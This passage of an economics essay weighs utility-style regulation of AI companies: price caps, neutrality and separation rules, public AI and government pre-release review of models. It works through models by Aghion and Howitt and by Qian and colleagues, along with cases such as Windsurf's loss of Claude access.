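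A regulator would also have to decide which unit the price cap applies to. Suppose a model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens to fix a piece of software, so the job costs $1. If the regulator caps the price at $5 per million tokens and the next model uses 200,000 tokens for the same job, the customer still pays $1. The regulator could instead cap the price of a finished job, but it would need to judge whether the job was done equally well. A company could also stay within the cap by giving customers a smaller model without telling them, as telephone companies under price caps could save money by letting service deteriorate.

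Lower prices would also increase demand, and AI companies can't always get enough chips to meet it. If a price cap raised demand by 50% and the company could serve only 20% more, some customers would have to wait or accept limits. The customers served wouldn't necessarily be the ones who valued the service most, so part of the gain in static efficiency would be lost.

Even the strictest cap would save OpenAI's paying customers worldwide about $7 billion a year, and people on its free plan would save nothing. The estimated surplus that Americans get from all chatbots grew by $56 billion between 2025 and 2026. Much of that growth came from new users, and OpenAI was responsible for only part of it. Still, a cap on the whole industry could cost users more than it saved them even if it slowed improvement only modestly.

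### Profits that pay for the next model

Goldstein and Salib object to price and quality regulation mainly because of its effect on research. They rely on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, companies do research in the hope of winning a monopoly, which lasts until somebody else invents something better. Roughly,

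value of taking the lead = π ÷ (r + h)

where π is the leader's yearly profit, r is the interest rate, and h is the rate at which rivals overtake leaders. If a leading AI company earns $3 billion a year, the interest rate is 10%, and leads last six months on average (so h is 2), taking the lead is worth about $1.4 billion. A company would spend $1 billion on research to get it. If a price cap halved the profit, the lead would be worth about $0.7 billion and the company would not do the research. The result would be almost the same if there were no cap and rivals caught up in three months.

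Goldstein and Salib conclude that innovation is fastest when companies face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they can't profit from success. This idea comes more from a 2005 study by Aghion, Howitt and three others than from the 1992 model. The study found that innovation among British companies first rose and then fell as competition increased. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may already be near the best level of competition, with about four leading companies and others close behind. They don't estimate what that level is, so the theory is also consistent with a market that has too few leading companies or too many.

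Goldstein and Salib also argue that a traditional utility commission, which gives one company the market and approves its plans, is a poor fit for AI. Even leading AI researchers disagree about which methods will work, so they think it is better to let many companies make large bets and see which succeed. This is persuasive, and the history of voice mail supports it. But Sitaraman and other advocates of utility rules don't necessarily want a single protected company. Goldstein and Salib accept that several of the other proposals would increase competition, and they are much less critical of those.

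The objection to price caps is strongest for the newest models, whose profits pay for research. A cap on older models would do less harm, but it would also save customers less, because rivals already push down the price of anything an open-weight model can do.

In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) warn that turnover among leading AI companies could still produce a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader takes advantage of its customers for a few months before losing its place. One company might also eventually stay in front if small leads build on one another. So far, the lead has changed hands. By the figures they cite, OpenAI's share of business spending on access to models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic had 40%.

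### Equal treatment for businesses that build on a model

Ramzanali and Rajan want AI companies to treat similar customers alike, and to apply the same rule to their own applications. They do not propose to control the general level of prices. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool let users choose among models from several companies.

In early May 2025, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic said it was prioritizing lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan added that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, also competed with Windsurf. Some Windsurf users left for other products. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, Google hired Windsurf's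 chief executive, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained.

The case shows that an AI company can suddenly cut off a business that depends on it, but it is weaker evidence of lasting harm to users. Windsurf offered more than 20 models by late 2025, and its default model was again based on Claude. Users who left could find similar tools elsewhere. The larger harm may be that some products were never built because investors feared a similar cutoff, but the case can't show how many.

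Ramzanali and Rajan include a draft law based on the 1934 act that governed AT&T. It would prohibit "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. An AI company could still sell faster service at a higher price, as long as similar customers could buy it on the same terms. The draft would also

- ban extra charges for switching to another model or using several at once;
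- stop a company from favoring its own products or partners when computing power is scarce;
- stop it from using an application's private business information to compete with that application;
- restrict the sale of a model in a bundle with other products;
- require it to publish its prices and its rules for refusing service.

Companies could still refuse customers for reasons such as fraud, security and sanctions.

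Parts of the draft are very broad. It sets no minimum company size, so it would cover a new start-up as well as OpenAI, whereas the European Union's Digital Markets Act applies only to very large companies. Its loose definition of a foundation model could include an ordinary spam filter. Its rule on bundles might force a company that sells a chatbot and a coding tool in one monthly plan to sell them separately, even if most subscribers liked having both.

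The draft also doesn't clearly let a company refuse to serve a rival that might copy its model. Companies that are behind can train on a leading model's answers, so a duty to serve them could shorten the leader's advantage. This would help users now by bringing cheaper rivals sooner, but it would reduce the reward for developing the model.

Equal prices may not be enough to protect independent applications. Suppose a heavy user of a coding tool needs tokens that cost the AI company $40 a month to supply. The company charges every application $60 for these tokens, including, on paper, its own. Running the application costs another $10, and the company sells its own tool for $65.

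| | Company's own tool | Independent tool |
|---|---|---|
| Price the user pays | $65 | $65 |
| Real cost of the tokens | $40 | $60 |
| Cost of running the tool | $10 | $10 |
| Profit | $15 | −$5 |

Both tools face the same official token price, but the independent one loses money. A regulator could require the company to charge at least $70 for its own tool so that an equally efficient rival could survive. Users would then pay $5 more each month for competition that might help them later. The regulator could instead cap the company's token price at $55, which would help users immediately but would be price control. Equal treatment alone had the same weakness in the WhatsApp case.

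The strongest argument for neutrality is that it would encourage investment in AI applications. Around half of the companies in two recent groups at Y Combinator, a program for start-ups, were building such applications, and most of these relied on other companies' models. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that these companies will invest more if they know that model makers won't cut them off for succeeding. Goldstein and Salib are concerned mainly with innovation by model makers, so their view doesn't contradict this argument. A neutrality rule would move some of the reward from model makers to application makers. Nobody has measured whether users would gain more from the extra applications than they would lose from slower progress in models.

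Competition between model companies already gives application makers some protection, because a tool that works with several models can survive losing one. A company could also attract customers by promising never to cut them off. Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that companies would keep such promises without government pressure, and they prefer an act of Congress to years of antitrust suits. But Congress may not act soon. After the November elections, Schneier and Sanders complained in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026) that Democrats still had no compelling plan for AI.

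### Separating models from applications

A stricter rule would stop the owner of one layer from doing business in another. Narechania and Sitaraman compare this to a 1906 law that barred railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in, so that they had no reason to favor their own coal over a competitor's. Such a rule is easier to enforce than neutrality because a regulator only has to know what a company owns, not whether it is slowing down a rival's requests.

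If Congress separated models from applications, OpenAI could not own both GPT and ChatGPT. The immediate effect on prices would depend on how much competition the new ChatGPT company faced. In the worked example of a utility, one company sells to customers at 60 and each unit costs 20. If it were split into a model company and an application company, each with a monopoly, the model company would charge the application company 60, and the application company would charge users 80. Only 20 people would buy instead of 40, and consumer surplus would fall from 800 to 200, because each company adds its own markup and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. If many applications competed, they would charge only what the model cost them. The price would then stay at 60, so separation alone wouldn't lower prices even with strong competition among applications.

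Separating AI models from the applications built on them could also slow improvement. ChatGPT's subscribers help pay for OpenAI's models, and a company that runs both the model and the application can design them together. But a separate model company would have no reason to hold back its best model from independent applications.

Narechania and Sitaraman make a stronger case for separating cloud computing from everything built on it. They would treat it much like electricity, as a standard product that any business can buy. The FTC found that one large cloud company had given an AI company it partnered with priority over a start-up for access to scarce chips. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that open-weight models don't solve this problem, because most businesses still need someone else's computers to run them. They give the example of Amazon, which launched a cloud database based on the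 open-source database MongoDB and competed with MongoDB's developers.

But moving into another layer can increase competition. Google's own chips compete with Nvidia's, as Goldstein and Salib point out, and a rule barring cloud companies from the chip business would have prevented this. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that regulators might let a company combine chips and cloud computing while barring it from models and applications. Separation could also cut off a source of funding for AI companies, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested billions in ones that buy their computing power.

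Some advocates expect a financial crisis to make such changes possible. A March 2026 white paper, described on the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page, suggests what Congress might do if the AI boom ends in a crash. Its proposals include a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

### Competition among applications

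Neutrality and separation are both meant to increase competition among applications. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) built an economic model to test when more of this competition helps users. It has one AI company and two identical firms that build competing products on the company's AI model. Their main example is AI assistants for lawyers. Harvey and Thomson Reuters both sell one, and both have fine-tuned OpenAI's models (trained them further) on legal data.

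In the model, demand for the first firm's product is

1 − p₁ + q₁ − θp(p₁ − p₂) + θq(q₁ − q₂)

where p is price and q is quality. The two θ terms measure how readily customers switch to a cheaper product or a better one. Each firm can improve its product by using more data for fine-tuning. This costs the firm money to prepare the data and costs the AI company computing power, and both costs rise with the square of the amount of data. The AI company first sets its prices for fine-tuning and for each query. The firms then choose how much data to use and, last, what to charge their customers.

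Stronger price competition can hurt users. A firm that earns less from each sale also gains less by improving its product, so it does less fine-tuning. The AI company partly offsets this by charging less for fine-tuning, but Qian and colleagues find that users still lose overall when both kinds of cost are low, because firms would otherwise have done a lot of fine-tuning.

The table, calculated from their equations, shows the effect of doubling θp from 0.5 to 1 when θq is 0.5, the data cost is 0.42, and quality without fine-tuning is zero.

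| Computing cost | Price competition | Price | Quality | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.16) | Weaker | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Low (0.16) | Stronger | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| High (1.16) | Weaker | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| High (1.16) | Stronger | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Stronger competition leaves users worse off when computing is cheap, because it cuts the price by 8% but quality by 18%. When computing is expensive, there is little fine-tuning for competition to reduce, so users gain from the lower price.

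Subsidies for computing, by contrast, always help users, but Qian and colleagues find that they are worth their cost only when computing and data are cheap. In the same example with weaker price competition, a 30% subsidy gives users 1.32 for every 1 the government spends if computing is cheap, but only 0.67 if it is expensive. Beijing's city government pays up to 30% of such costs and Shenzhen's up to 50%. In the model, governments may need to rely less on price competition and more on subsidies as computing gets cheaper.

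In the economic model, stronger competition over quality always helps users but reduces the profits of the firms that make the applications. A regulator might encourage such competition by punishing false claims, as the FTC did when DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" that could not do what the company promised.

These results apply more to rules for applications than to utility rules for AI models. The AI company in the economic model has no rivals, charges both firms the same prices and owns no application of its own, so the model can't be used to predict what neutrality or separation would do. Real application makers can also threaten to switch to another AI model. Qian and colleagues did not estimate the costs in any actual market, so a regulator would not know whether users of legal assistants, for example, would gain or lose from stronger price competition.

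### Publicly funded models

Governments could also provide AI themselves. Sitaraman (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, uses "public AI" to mean publicly owned computing, data and models, together with utility-style regulation of private companies. Economic Security Project's *Public Options* notes that each way of providing AI publicly involves trade-offs, including how much the government must be able to do itself and how much it still relies on private companies.

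A public model could be close to ideal for static efficiency, because taxpayers would cover the cost of training and users would pay only the cost of answering their requests. Unlike the public social networks that Mueller-Bloch and Ciriello proposed, a public chatbot would be useful even if nobody else used it. But if training costs $1 billion and raising each dollar of tax wastes another 25 cents, the model is worth building only if it gives people at least $1.25 billion more in value than they could get without it. An ordinary public chatbot might not add that much, since anyone can already download a model that is a few months behind the best. Running an existing open-weight model on public computers would be much cheaper.

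Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public project could keep up with the leading companies, some of which have reportedly offered engineers $100 million to change jobs. They also expect public money to replace some private investment instead of adding to it. They would support a public laboratory whose goal the market is unlikely to pursue. Harvard's Ash Center similarly emphasizes researchers and public-interest projects that companies have neglected, and it wants governments to depend less on firms whose interests may conflict with theirs. These aims are reasonable, but most of the benefit would not show up as consumer surplus for chatbot users.

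Public subsidies to private companies can help or hurt competition. In 2022 Congress provided $52.7 billion for American chip production and research. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that such money can extend the lead of dominant companies, and they want officials to consider competition when choosing whom to fund.

The Vanderbilt white paper on a crash describes another route to public AI, turning abandoned data centers into a public cloud. If the chips have already been bought and would otherwise sit idle, it is efficient to let people use them for little more than the cost of electricity and maintenance. Those fees would not pay for the next generation of chips, and private cloud companies that survived the crash would have to compete with a subsidized rival.

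Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest that AI companies could share their profits with users. In Benzell and Collis's model of Facebook, a similar policy raised total welfare more than any other they tested. But Facebook was very profitable, while the leading AI companies have been spending more than they earn. Goldstein and Salib conclude that there are no profits to share yet, and that taking money from research would probably leave society worse off.

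### Permission to release a model

Utility regulators often decide who may enter a market. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) listed entry restrictions and licensing among the utility tools that governments might apply to AI. The US government has since gained considerable influence over which models companies release, more because of concerns about security than about prices.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's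 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticize the government for steering advanced AI with laws written for other purposes. They want Congress to create an expert agency. Clear rules would make it easier for companies to plan, but getting permission would still take time and money.

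The delay matters because the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the leading models. If a leading company had to hold back a finished model for 30 days and its open-weight rivals did not, it would have about two months alone on the market instead of three. The cost of a review matters more to small companies. A $20 million review would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would be four times the cost of DeepSeek's V3 training run.

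Reviews may still be worthwhile, because a model that helps criminals break into hospitals harms people who never used it, and consumer surplus doesn't include harm to them. But if the reviews keep companies out of the market, there is less competition and users pay more. In the worked example, the price is 40 with three companies. If one of them can't get a license, the price rises to about 47 and consumer surplus falls from 1,800 to about 1,420. Officials might then want to cap prices to control the market power that licensing helped create, and they would have to decide which research costs to count when setting the cap.
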